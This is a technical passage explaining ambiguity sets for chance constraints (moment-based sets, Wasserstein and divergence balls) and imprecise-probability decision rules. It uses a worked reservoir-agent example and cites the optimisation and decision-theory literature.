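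Zymler and colleagues instead combine the constraints into one loss, the largest amount by which the plan violates any of them. They then require the loss's conditional value-at-risk, its average in the worst ε share of cases, to be at most zero under every distribution in the set. This ensures that the worst-case probability of breaking any constraint is at most ε. For a single linear constraint, the requirement is equivalent to the robust limit. For several constraints, how closely it matches that limit depends on the weight given to each violation. The right weights make it essentially exact, but finding the best plan and weights together is hard, so their algorithm alternates between improving the plan and improving the weights, and may not reach the best solution.

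They tested the method on a simulated hydropower reservoir that had to stay between a minimum and a maximum level for five periods, which makes ten constraints. The operator knew the mean, covariance and range of the inflows. At a joint limit of 5%, the operator earned 20.5% more with the method than with an equal division of ε, but at 1% the operator earned no more.

### When the variance is also an estimate

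All these guarantees take σ as known, so the agent can still be optimistic about the variance, though no longer about the shape of the distribution. If it estimates σ at 10 cm and the true value is 12 cm, its 99.5 cm of free height allows a worst-case probability of 1.4%. The robust limit also increases what the agent gains from a low estimate, since each centimetre off the estimate now frees 10 cm for storage, compared with 2.3 cm under the normal distribution.

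The mean can be uncertain as well. A set of distributions with fixed moments leaves out this uncertainty, which *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) calls worrying because estimates of mean financial returns are notoriously imprecise, however frequently the data are sampled.

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, let the moments vary too. For a single quantity with estimated mean m and standard deviation s, their set contains every distribution that satisfies two conditions:

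- the true mean lies within √γ₁ s of m;
- the average squared distance from m is at most γ₂s².

Zhang and colleagues worked out the exact robust limit for this set. The multiplier of s becomes

√γ₁ + √[(1 − ε)(γ₂ − γ₁)/ε] if γ₁/γ₂ ≤ ε, and √(γ₂/ε) otherwise

To allow for the operator's figure of 12 cm and a mean error of up to 1 cm, the reservoir agent would set γ₁ = 1²/10² = 0.01 and γ₂ = (12² + 1²)/10² = 1.45. The multiplier rises from 9.95 to 12.0, so the agent leaves 120 cm. This adds about 20 cm, which is modest compared with the increase from 23.3 to 99.5 cm.

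It is hard to know how large γ₂ should be. Zhang and colleagues suggest splitting the data in half, building the set from one half and widening it until it covers the moments of the other. But both halves can miss the same rare event. If the two-point distribution for σ = 10 cm were true, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no surge in 100 nights, and then every recorded error would be −1 cm. The estimated variance would be zero in both halves, and multiplying it by γ₂ would leave it at zero. So the agent can calculate too small a margin under the same distribution that makes a wide one necessary. Without some assumption about how large an error can be, no amount of data can set an upper bound on the variance, because an event too rare to have occurred yet could add any amount to it.

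### Where such a limit is useful

More data makes the estimates of the mean and variance more precise, but a set defined by exact moments still contains the two-point distribution. Even after a million nights of errors that follow a perfect bell curve, the agent must leave a margin of 9.95σ. Delage and Ye's set shrinks as the estimates improve, but the margin it requires only falls toward the same 9.95σ. Küçükyavuz and Jiang note that moment-based sets are more cautious than distance-based ones, such as Wasserstein balls, when plenty of data is available.

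A moment-based set therefore suits an agent with a reliable variance, little evidence about the tail, and a risk limit of perhaps 1% or 5%. The variance should come from long records or engineering knowledge, preferably supplied by someone other than the agent. At a 5% limit, the required margin is 2.8 standard deviations if the distribution has a single peak, which many operators could accept. At one in a million, the margin is 1,000 standard deviations, or 667 with a single peak, and few useful actions would meet it.

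The method also works only when the harm occurs because a measurable quantity, such as a water level, a temperature or total spending, crosses a threshold. An AI agent deleting the wrong database is a yes-or-no event. If 1 stands for deletion and 0 for no deletion, the mean is P(H), and only one distribution on those two values has that mean, so an operator who trusts the agent's estimate of the mean has already accepted its estimate of the risk.

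## What if the truth is assumed to lie near a reference distribution?

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that a moment-based set always contains some distributions that enough data could rule out. Since at least 2007, researchers have also built ambiguity sets around a reference distribution, written P̂.

The reference distribution, P̂, usually gives equal weight to each recorded observation. The set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of P̂. If P̂ approaches the true distribution as data accumulate, and the distance shrinks to zero, the robust limit becomes the ordinary limit.

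The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to get from the reference distribution to another, while divergences measure how much the probability weights have to change. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats both, along with moment-based sets, as standard ways to define the set of distributions to consider. The choice among these matters most for rare harms.

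### Moving probability mass

Picture the reference distribution as a heap of sand along a ruler, with the most sand over the likeliest forecast errors. To turn it into another distribution P, one has to carry sand from some places to others. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance travelled, over all the sand, under the cheapest plan:

W(P, P̂) = min E|X − Y|

Here X follows P, Y follows P̂, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing their outcomes. A Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every P with W(P, P̂) ≤ θ. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the radius as a budget for transport.

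For the reservoir, the distance is in centimetres. If σ is 10 cm and θ is 0.01σ, then θ is 0.1 cm. The ball then includes a distribution in which the water is a millimetre higher every morning. It also includes one in which the water is a metre higher on one morning in a thousand, because that also averages a millimetre. Both are the same distance from the reference distribution, although only the rare large error is harmful.

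### How the worst case uses the budget

Suppose the agent has records of 200 nights. The largest forecast errors were 28, 24, 22 and 21 cm, and the agent plans to leave 30 cm of free height, so none of the recorded errors would have caused overtopping. We can find the worst-case probability by imagining an opponent who may change the recorded errors and wants as many as possible to reach 30 cm, the top of the dam.

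Each record carries 1/200 of the probability, so an average movement of 0.1 cm allows 20 cm of movement in total. The opponent should start with the record nearest the unsafe region, because it is the cheapest to move, and should take it only as far as the edge:

1. Moving the 28 cm error to 30 cm costs 2 cm.
2. Moving the 24 cm error costs 6 cm, and moving the 22 cm error costs 8 cm. The opponent has now spent 16 cm.
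3. The 21 cm error is 9 cm away and only 4 cm of the budget remains, so the opponent moves 4/9 of its probability.
4. All other records stay where they are.

The result is 3.44 records out of 200, a worst-case probability of 1.7%. The plan therefore breaks a 1% limit, even though its risk in the raw records is zero. Chen and colleagues give this construction as a theorem and credit it to earlier work by Blanchet and Murthy and by Gao and Kleywegt. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, as long as one can calculate each record's distance to the unsafe region. Records that are already unsafe do not need to be moved and count in full.

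### The limit as a condition on the nearest records

The same reasoning gives an exact test. Let d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N be the distances from the N records to the unsafe region, in increasing order. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any θ above zero, a plan meets the robust limit if and only if

(1/N) (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_εN) ≥ θ

If εN is not a whole number, only part of the last distance counts. The left-hand side is the least movement needed to make a share ε of the records unsafe. If it is at least θ, no distribution in the ball gives the harm a probability above ε.

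With 200 nights and a 1% limit, only the two nearest records matter. If the free height is h, their distances are h − 28 and h − 24, and the test requires (2h − 52)/200 ≥ 0.1. The agent must therefore leave at least 36 cm, which is the average of the two largest errors (26 cm) plus θ/ε (10 cm).

An average over the worst ε share of cases is a conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which Zymler and colleagues used for joint constraints. For a loss L, the general definition also covers distributions with jumps:

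CVaR_ε(L) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(L − τ, 0)]/ε }

For a standard normal variable and ε = 1%, the CVaR is 2.67. Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, and Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, independently rewrote the robust limit in terms of CVaR:

θ/ε + CVaR_ε(−d) ≤ 0

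In words, the ε share of outcomes nearest the unsafe region must lie at least θ/ε away from it on average.

The formula also works when the reference is a smooth curve. Suppose the reference for the forecast error is a normal distribution with mean zero, and θ = 0.01σ. The most dangerous 1% of outcomes begins at 2.33σ and averages 2.67σ. If all of it is moved to the top of the dam, at kσ, the probability moved times the average distance is about 0.01 × (k − 2.67)σ. Setting this equal to the budget θ gives k = 3.67. The exact answer is 3.66, because a few of those outcomes already lie beyond the top and don't need to be moved.

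The free height therefore rises from 23.3 cm to 36.6 cm, far less than the 99.5 cm that Cantelli's bound requires. If the errors follow the normal reference distribution, the true chance of overtopping is about 0.013% a night.

The exact formula assigns distance zero to any night when the water overtops the dam, whether by a centimetre or a metre. Planners often replace −d with the overshoot, which makes the problem convex and therefore much easier to solve. This version is stricter, because a few very large overshoots can raise the average. Here it adds only a third of a millimetre to the margin, but Chen and colleagues show that in other problems it can lead to much worse decisions than the exact formula.

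### Very small limits

The margin of 3.67σ is the sum of a tail average and θ/ε, and θ/ε grows much faster as the limit becomes stricter. At a limit of 1% a year, or 0.0027% a night, the tail average of the normal reference rises only from 2.67σ to 4.26σ, while θ/ε rises from 1σ to 365σ. A radius of one millimetre then requires 36.9 m of free height, although 4.03σ, or 40 cm, would be enough if the reference were correct.

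The ball contains a distribution in which the water rises about 36 m above the forecast on one night in 36,500, because a surge that rare adds only a millimetre to the average movement. With this radius, the Wasserstein margin exceeds Cantelli's once the limit is stricter than about one in 9,000. By then nearly all of the margin comes from the radius, so the extra information in the reference no longer helps.

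Deo and Murthy prove that this problem is general. However thin the reference distribution's tail, a Wasserstein ball around it contains distributions with a power-law tail, in which the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases. The robust plan's cost then grows at a different rate from the ordinary plan's.

How fast the margin grows as ε shrinks depends on the order p of the Wasserstein distance, which averages the p-th power of each movement and then takes the p-th root. The margin grows as 1/ε with order 1, which we have used so far, and as 1/√ε with order 2, like Cantelli's. Under order 2, a metre-high surge on one night in a thousand counts as a distance of 3.2 cm, well outside a ball of radius 0.1 cm. The reservoir agent would need a margin of 2.56σ for a limit of 1% a night and about 6.2σ for 1% a year. These margins are smaller because the order-2 ball leaves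 out distributions with rare, very large errors. The choice of order is therefore an assumption about the tail, and the records contain little evidence about it.

### Reweighting instead of moving

A divergence compares the probability that two distributions give to each outcome and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, build ambiguity sets from a broad family, the φ-divergences:

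D_φ(P‖P̂) = Σ P̂(y) φ[P(y)/P̂(y)]

The function φ is convex and zero at 1, so the divergence is zero if P and P̂ agree. Setting φ(x) = x ln x − x + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and φ(x) = |x − 1| gives twice the total variation distance.

Total variation is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under P̂. In a ball of radius d, the worst-case probability of harm is therefore P̂(H) + d, capped at 1. The agent can meet the limit by requiring P̂(H) ≤ ε − d instead of P̂(H) ≤ ε. With ε = 1% and d = 0.5%, it needs P̂(H) ≤ 0.5%, so the margin rises from 2.33σ to 2.58σ. With d at or above 1%, no action passes, because under a normal reference every free height has some chance of overtopping.

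The seemingly small margin of 2.58σ depends on a radius of 0.5%, which is a demanding assumption. In the storm example, the agent settled on a normal distribution with σ = 11.4 cm, while the true distribution mixed ordinary nights with storms. The total variation distance between the two is about 6%. A ball wide enough to include the truth would rule out every plan under any limit stricter than that.

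Other divergences work in a similar way. The cheapest way to raise the probability of H is to multiply the weight of every outcome in H by the same factor, so only P̂(H) matters. Jiang and Guan proved in the 2016 version of their paper that the robust limit is equivalent to an ordinary one under the reference, at a lower level ε′ that a simple numerical search can find. For a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius η, it solves

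ε ln(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − ε′)] = η

With ε = 1% and η = 0.01, ε′ is 0.16% and the margin is 2.95σ. But ε′ falls roughly in proportion to exp(−η/ε), so stricter limits soon require extreme margins. A limit of 1% a year requires a margin of 27σ at the same radius. The χ² divergence, with φ(x) = (x − 1)²/2, lowers ε′ only to about ε²/(2η), which reduces the margin for that yearly limit to 5.4σ.

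Deo and Murthy measured what this does to costs in 2025. In their transport problem, five factories supply 50 distribution centres, and the planner has to meet uncertain demand with a given reliability. They compared the cost of a plan that is robust over a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 with the cost of the ordinary plan:

| Demand | Extra cost at 95% reliability | Extra cost at 99.2% reliability |
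|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | 33% | 120% |
| Heavy-tailed | 235% | 9,067% |

The formula for ε′ helps to explain these figures. At 95% reliability, the robust planner has to prepare for shortfalls that occur 0.27% of the time under the reference distribution. At 99.2%, that probability falls to about one in 90 million. When demand has a light tail, such a rare shortfall is not much larger than one on an ordinary bad day, but a heavy tail can make it many times larger. The two rows also differ in that the light-tailed case had one joint constraint for all centres, while the heavy-tailed case had a separate one for each.

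Costs stayed within the same order of magnitude when Deo and Murthy used a φ that grows exponentially. They also prove that the plan's cost rises by at most a constant factor, however strict the limit, if the set fixes the distribution of each uncertain quantity and leaves open only how the quantities vary together. This would help an operator who knows how each of ten rivers behaves but not how often they flood together. It does not help with the single reservoir, where the operator doesn't know the distribution of the one uncertain quantity.

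### Outcomes with zero probability

If the reference gives a harm zero probability, so does every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around it. Any positive probability on that harm would make the ratio P(y)/P̂(y) infinite, and because the Kullback-Leibler φ grows faster than x, the divergence would be infinite too. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this as a well-known shortcoming. Total variation does not have this problem, because its φ grows only in proportion to x, so moving probability to a new outcome adds a finite amount to the divergence.

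In the records of 200 nights, the largest error was 28 cm. A Kullback-Leibler ball around those records contains only distributions that reweight the same 200 errors, so the worst-case probability of overtopping a 29 cm margin is zero, however large the radius. With the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 cm, that probability is about 2%, because the ball also includes distributions with errors larger than any recorded.

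One remedy is to smooth the records into a continuous curve before drawing the ball. Chen and colleagues note that Jiang and Guan do this with a kernel density estimator, which replaces each record with a small bump. The width and shape of the bumps then determine how much probability lies beyond the largest record, so an agent that chooses them sets much of its own risk estimate.

### Choosing the radius

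If the ball contains the true distribution, meeting the robust limit guarantees meeting the ordinary one. *Stochastic MPC with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Mark and Liu, 2020) uses a theorem that, for any number of independent records and any confidence level 1 − β, gives a radius θ at which the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. This radius shrinks to zero as records accumulate. The theorem assumes that the true distribution has a light tail, but whether it does is a large part of what a dam operator would want to find out.

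For normal errors, the average Wasserstein distance between the distribution of N records and the true distribution is about 1.3σ/√N, or 0.09σ with 200 nights. A ball of that radius requires a margin of 11.8σ at a 1% limit, which is more than the 9.95σ from Cantelli's bound. The Wasserstein margin falls below Cantelli's after about ten months of records. The agent needs around 16,600 nights, or 45 years, to reduce the average distance to the 0.01σ in the earlier example. A high-confidence guarantee at that radius would take even longer, because the radius must be larger than the average distance.

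Under the limit of 1% a year, getting the average distance small enough to add just 1σ to the margin would take about two billion nights. The calculation also assumes that the nights are independent and the river does not change.

A parametric reference, such as a fitted normal distribution, needs less data but can be wrong in ways that more data won't fix. In the storm example, the agent's normal distribution is about 1 cm (0.09σ) from the truth. A ball around it that includes the truth requires about 1.3 m of free height at 1% a night, more than the 1.13 m that Cantelli's bound requires.

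The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of uncertain quantities grows. For K quantities, with K above 2, the radius shrinks only as N raised to the power −1/K. Halving it takes four times as much data for one quantity and about a thousand times as much for ten. For one fixed plan, the agent can avoid this by recording only a single number each night, measuring how close that night came to disaster. But if it compares 200 plans this way, the optimizer's curse returns.

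These radii are often too large to be useful, so Xie recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation. The planner sets aside part of the data, computes plans for several radii from the rest, and keeps a radius whose plan performs well on the part set aside. This works for limits of 5% or 10%. When harms are rare, usually none of the plans fails on the data set aside. Every radius then passes, and the smallest radius gives the plan with the best objective value.

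Each millimetre taken off the radius θ frees 10 cm of storage under a limit of 1% a night, and 36 m under a limit of 1% a year. An agent that sets its own radius therefore has a strong reason to keep it small, so someone else may have to set it.

### Solving the problem

For one reservoir, the agent can sort its records and average the worst few. Plans with many decisions are harder because each decision changes which records lie nearest the unsafe region. Hota and colleagues note that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, even with linear constraints. Chen and colleagues turn common cases into mixed-integer programs with one yes-or-no variable for each record. An ordinary chance constraint on sampled data also needs those variables, so robustness adds little to the size of the program.

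Problems with many records are still hard to solve in practice. Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Strong Formulations for Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Left-Hand Side Uncertainty*, gave a commercial solver one hour for each problem. In a resource-planning task using the standard formulation, the solver failed to find a proven best plan in 75 of 100 cases with 100 records each, and in all 100 cases with 300 records each. With their tighter formulation, it solved 98 of those 200 cases. The tighter formulation worked better on a portfolio task, where the solver finished most cases with 500 or 1,000 records within a couple of minutes but solved none with the standard formulation. But 1,000 records is still far fewer than the 16,600 that a small radius would require for the reservoir.

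### Harms that have never occurred

A Wasserstein ball can account for an unseen harm only through its distance from recorded outcomes. A record of water at 28 cm is informative about the risk of water at 30 cm because the two levels are close. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) applies the idea to events that either happen or don't. Records of rare events are too sparse for reliable estimates of moments, but a Wasserstein ball can still cover combinations that never occurred. For example, if one gauge stuck on some recorded nights and another stuck on others, a night when both stick differs from those nights by only one gauge, so the ball can include it.

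A single yes-or-no harm has no such structure. Suppose an AI agent might delete the wrong database, with 1 for deletion and 0 for no deletion. These outcomes are a distance of 1 apart, so the worst-case probability is the recorded frequency plus θ, as with total variation. If the agent has never deleted the wrong database, a 1% limit requires θ ≤ 1%. Justifying that bound with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent trials without a deletion, and those trials alone would support the conclusion that the risk is at most 1%.

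To learn more from the data, someone has to define which events count as near misses. An agent that nearly ran the deletion command but stopped at a confirmation prompt may be closer to the harm than one that only read the files. The records don't show how much closer, and a scale that rated every past action as far from harm would let almost any plan pass.

### When the action changes the distribution

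All the calculations above keep the records fixed while the agent varies its plan. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the uncertain quantity is exogenous, meaning that the decision does not influence it. The reservoir agent may break this assumption. Suppose that filling the reservoir to a high level means pumping faster, which makes the gauges less accurate and doubles σ to 20 cm. The margin of 36.6 cm, calculated from records of slower pumping, then gives a 3.4% chance of overtopping. The new distribution lies about 8 cm from the old one, which is 80 times the radius of the ball.

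Widening the ball to 8 cm would protect against this, but it would require more than 8 m of free height at a 1% limit. It is better to let the set depend on the action, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) does. The robust limit becomes

sup P(H) ≤ ε, taken over all P in 𝒫(a)

Each action a now has its own reference and its own radius. Slow pumping can have a small radius based on years of records, while fast pumping has a large one until somebody has tested it. The agent then can't justify an unfamiliar action with data from familiar ones. But it needs either records of each kind of action or a model of how actions affect the water, and that model could also be misspecified. Where other people react to the agent, as drivers may react to autonomous cars, the records for an action can also go out of date once the agent takes it often.

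### Moment-based, Wasserstein and divergence sets

The table below gives the reservoir's margins in units of σ. The Wasserstein and divergence columns use a normal reference, and radii are not comparable between different kinds of ball. Without an ambiguity set, the normal distribution requires a margin of 2.33σ for a risk limit of 1% a night and 4.03σ for 1% a year.

| | Moment-based set | Wasserstein ball (order 1) | Divergence ball |
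|---|---|---|---|
| What must be known | Mean and variance | A reference, a radius, and a meaningful distance between outcomes | A reference that gives some probability to every relevant harm, and a radius |
| Margin at 1% a night | 9.95σ, or 6.59σ with a single peak | 3.66σ with θ = 0.01σ | 2.58σ with total variation of 0.5%; 2.95σ with Kullback-Leibler radius 0.01 |
| Margin at 1% a year | 191σ | 369σ with the same θ | No plan passes with total variation of 0.5%; 27σ with Kullback-Leibler radius 0.01 |
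| Effect of more data | Better estimates, but the margin never falls below 9.95σ at 1% | The radius can shrink to zero, but very slowly with many uncertain quantities | The radius can shrink to zero |
| Computation | Efficient for a single linear constraint with continuous decisions | Easy for one quantity; mixed-integer programs that can stall at a few hundred records for larger plans | As hard as an ordinary chance constraint with a lower ε |
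| How it fails | An underestimated variance makes the margin too small; strict limits rule out nearly everything | A radius set too small leaves out the truth; the margin grows as 1/ε | A Kullback-Leibler ball ignores harms absent from the reference; total variation allows nothing once the radius reaches ε |

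## What if no single probability is justified?

Wasserstein and divergence balls are centred on a distribution, and sometimes nobody can defend a choice of one. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will and can budget for the loss. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases with no comparable record to count, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, and an AI agent faces it whenever it does something for which nobody has useful records.

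Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) illustrates the difference with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When betting on the color of a single drawn ball, many people prefer red to black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability distribution supports both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow wins under either bet. People who choose this way are picking the bets with known chances, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

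A credal set can represent their belief. It contains every distribution that gives red 1/3, black some x between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets the lower probability of an event as the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which the person would sell one. For red, both are 33 cents. For black, the person would pay nothing for the ticket, would sell it only for 67 cents or more, and would decline to trade at prices in between.

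The upper probability of harm equals 1 minus the lower probability of no harm. A limit of 1% on the upper probability therefore requires a lower probability of at least 99% that the night passes without harm.

### A belief or a safeguard

Credal sets and ambiguity sets use the same mathematics but are judged by different standards. A credal set represents a belief, so it is wrong if it is narrower or wider than the evidence supports. An ambiguity set is often a safeguard against modelling error, so an engineer may have a definite belief about the river and still use a ball of distributions around it. The engineer may also choose the ball's radius because it performed well in tests, as in Xie's cross-validation, without believing that the true distribution lies inside.

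When new evidence arrives, an engineer can simply redraw a safeguard, but an agent whose belief is a set of probabilities needs a rule for updating that set. It also needs a rule for choosing actions based on the set.

### Five rules for choosing

Suppose the storm forecast has failed, and the reservoir agent's evidence supports only a storm chance between 10% and 50% tonight. A storm damages a full reservoir, while an emptier one has room to catch the extra water, which the operator can sell. The agent has four plans, with payoffs in thousands of dollars:

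| Plan | Payoff if calm | Payoff if storm | Expected payoff at 10% | Expected payoff at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fill | 100 | −100 | 80 | 0 |
| Medium fill | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Low fill | 20 | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Empty | 0 | 70 | 7 | 35 |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized maximin expected utility in 1989. Under this rule, the agent chooses the plan with the highest minimum expected payoff across all distributions in the set. The minimums are 0, 30, 24 and 7, so the agent chooses the medium fill.

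Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each plan by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected payoffs. With equal weights, the plans score 40, 30, 32 and 21, and the agent chooses the high fill. It chooses the medium fill only if the weight on the lowest payoff exceeds 0.625.

In the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), the agent assigns a probability to each distribution. It applies a concave function to the expected payoff under each distribution before averaging, which penalises plans that do well under some distributions and badly under others. Suppose the storm chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and the function is the square root. The high fill is worth as much as a guaranteed payoff of 20, the medium fill 30, the low fill 31.5 and emptying 18.3, so the agent chooses the low fill.

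The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits every plan that is best under at least one distribution in the set. The high fill is best if the storm chance is below one third, and the low fill is best if it is above one third. The medium fill is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it, even though maximin selects it.

Walley's rule, maximality, excludes a plan only if some other plan has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. The rule keeps the medium fill because it has a higher expected payoff than the high fill when the chance of a storm is 50%, and than the low fill when the chance is 10%. It excludes emptying the reservoir because the low fill has a higher expected payoff at every storm chance from 10% to 50%, even though emptying has a higher payoff if a storm comes.

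E-admissibility leaves two plans and maximality leaves three, so under either rule the agent needs another criterion to choose among them. Each of the other rules selects a single plan, but together they select three different plans from the same belief. An operator who gives an agent a credal set without a decision rule therefore leaves much of the decision open.

### The highest risk or the average risk

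A risk limit can apply to the upper probability of harm, which is the highest in the set of probabilities, or to an average over the set. Suppose the limit is 1% and the probability of a storm tonight is between 10% and 50%. With a high fill, water overtops the dam on 2.5% of storm nights and never on calm ones, so the risk is between 0.25% and 1.25%. The average is 0.75% if the two extremes have equal weight. The medium fill has a risk of 0.9% in any weather because it needs overnight pumping with a gauge that sometimes sticks. The medium fill meets the limit under either rule, but the high fill meets it only if the limit applies to the average.

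A limit on the average permits both plans, while a limit on the upper probability permits only the medium fill, even though that plan is riskier on average.

An average can't exceed the maximum, so for any single plan, a limit on the upper probability is at least as strict as a limit on the average. But if the weights are sound, limiting the upper probability can lead the agent to choose plans with more expected harm. An operator with hundreds of separate dams, some in stormy places and some in calm ones, might reasonably prefer the average, but people who live below one dam have less reason to. If the storm chance there is 50% all season, a high fill breaks the limit every night, and it looked acceptable only because of weights that nobody could justify.

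### Should probabilities be sharp?

Some philosophers think a rational degree of belief is always a single number. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga considers two bets on a hypothesis H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person is offered A and then immediately B, and knows in advance that both offers are coming. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so turning both down is a mistake.

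Someone with a sharp probability p for H never makes that mistake. Bet A is worth taking on its own if p is below 60%, and bet B if p is above 40%, so at least one of them is always worth taking. For someone whose probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Permissive rules such as maximality let this person decline both bets. Elga argues that the rules that would forbid this are implausible for other reasons.

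One reply is that the person should compare whole plans. A maximin agent would then take both bets, because a certain $5 is better than the $0 from declining both or the possible loss from taking only one. Elga objects that someone who has already turned down A faces the same choice about B as if A had never been offered, so having refused A should not affect whether they take B. Other defenders accept that a person may end up declining both. Sarah Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), compares such cases to changing one's mind, where each choice can be reasonable even if the pair is regrettable.

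James Joyce's *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) argues from evidence instead of bets. Assigning a single probability to drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn would imply more information than anyone has. But a single probability can also reflect thin evidence if it changes easily when new evidence arrives. A person may assign heads a 50% probability both for a coin with 10,000 recorded tosses and for an untested one, but ten heads in a row should substantially change only the second probability.

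An operator can accept Elga's argument about what a rational agent believes and still require risk to stay below the limit under every probability in a set. The agent's single probability may be wrong, or may be low because the agent benefits from a low estimate. But as the bets illustrate, an agent that checks each action separately can reject two actions that are safe together, such as opening an inlet and an outlet.

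### When the limit permits nothing

When the set of probabilities is wide, every action may break the limit. Suppose the storm chance again lies between 10% and 50%, and the agent has a 1% limit on the chance of flooding anyone. Holding the water back has a 3% chance of flooding people in a storm and no chance on a calm night. Releasing it early has a 1.5% chance of flooding walkers in the riverbed on a calm night and no chance in a storm, because they go there only in calm weather.

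Holding has an upper probability of 1.5% and releasing has one of 1.35%, so the limit rules out both. Yet each distribution in the set, taken alone, would allow at least one of them. Holding would be acceptable if the chance of a storm were known to be one third or less, and releasing would be acceptable if it were known to be one third or more.

An odd solution is to choose the action by lottery. If the agent holds with probability 1/3 and releases with probability 2/3, its risk before the draw is exactly 1% whatever the chance of a storm. After the draw, however, it is about to take an action the limit forbids. The operator has to decide whether the limit applies before or after the draw.

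Operators can avoid deadlock by naming a default action that is always available. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, proposes a backup policy for when the agent can't verify its main one. The backup performs less well but offers stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. The plan also suggests limiting the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

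In the flood example, the relative limit makes the answer depend on what counts as doing nothing. If it means holding the water, then holding causes no additional harm by definition, and releasing, at 1.35%, exceeds the limit. If the gates are already open and doing nothing means leaving them open, then releasing is permitted and holding is forbidden. At Taum Sauk, the pumps were already running, so doing nothing overfilled the reservoir. This kind of relative limit also ignores harm that the agent prevents, so if the agent floods one farm to save a town, only the harm to the farm counts.

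Deadlock also eases if the agent can place more confidence in some distributions in the set than in others. Say the agent has records of 20 comparable nights, two of them stormy. Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately does not narrow the set, because each one has a fixed storm chance. But the records are about 1,600 times as likely if that chance is 10% as if it is 50%. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung developed a decision theory that weights distributions by how well they predicted the data, and Dalrymple's plan cites it as relevant work. Their rule minimises the largest weighted regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best action under a given distribution.

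A risk limit could use the same weights and ignore any distribution whose weight, as a share of the highest weight, is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, storm chances up to about 30% remain and the upper probability is 0.9%, so the agent may hold the water. With a cut-off of 1%, chances up to about 40% remain and the upper probability is 1.2%, so the limit forbids holding it. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore has much the same power over the decision as someone setting the radius of a ball. Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) ties the required confidence to the stakes. On that approach, the 10% cut-off might be justified if the danger is a flooded car park, and the stricter one if a dam could collapse.

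### Plans that come apart

An agent that acts over many steps has to revise its set of distributions as it learns. Suppose it updates every distribution by Bayes' rule and then applies maximin. In Ellsberg's urn, it prefers to bet on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, because the probability that "red or yellow" wins could be as low as 1/3.

Someone now draws a ball, tells the agent that it is not yellow, and lets it switch bets. The chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3, so the agent switches to the bet that wins on red. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. The agent knew all this beforehand and still abandons its plan at the first opportunity. It would pay in advance for a lock on its first bet, then pay again to remove the lock. (In some other problems, every possible observation widens the range for an event, an effect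 called dilation.)

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) gave a condition that prevents such reversals, called rectangularity. A set of beliefs is rectangular if every belief it allows about the next observation can be combined with every belief it allows about what follows. The urn's set lacks this property, since the number of black balls determines both the chance of yellow and the share of red among the rest. Making it rectangular means adding the missing combinations. One of them pairs a zero chance of yellow with certainty that any non-yellow ball is red, which implies that all 90 balls are red. A bet on "black or yellow" could not win if that were true, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start. The agent is now consistent, but only because it no longer uses the one firm fact it had, that 30 balls are red.

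Robust Markov decision processes rely on this condition. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state s and the action a. The robust version replaces them with a set 𝒫(s, a). In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied the case in which the environment picks from each set independently. The value of a state under the best worst-case plan then satisfies

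V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

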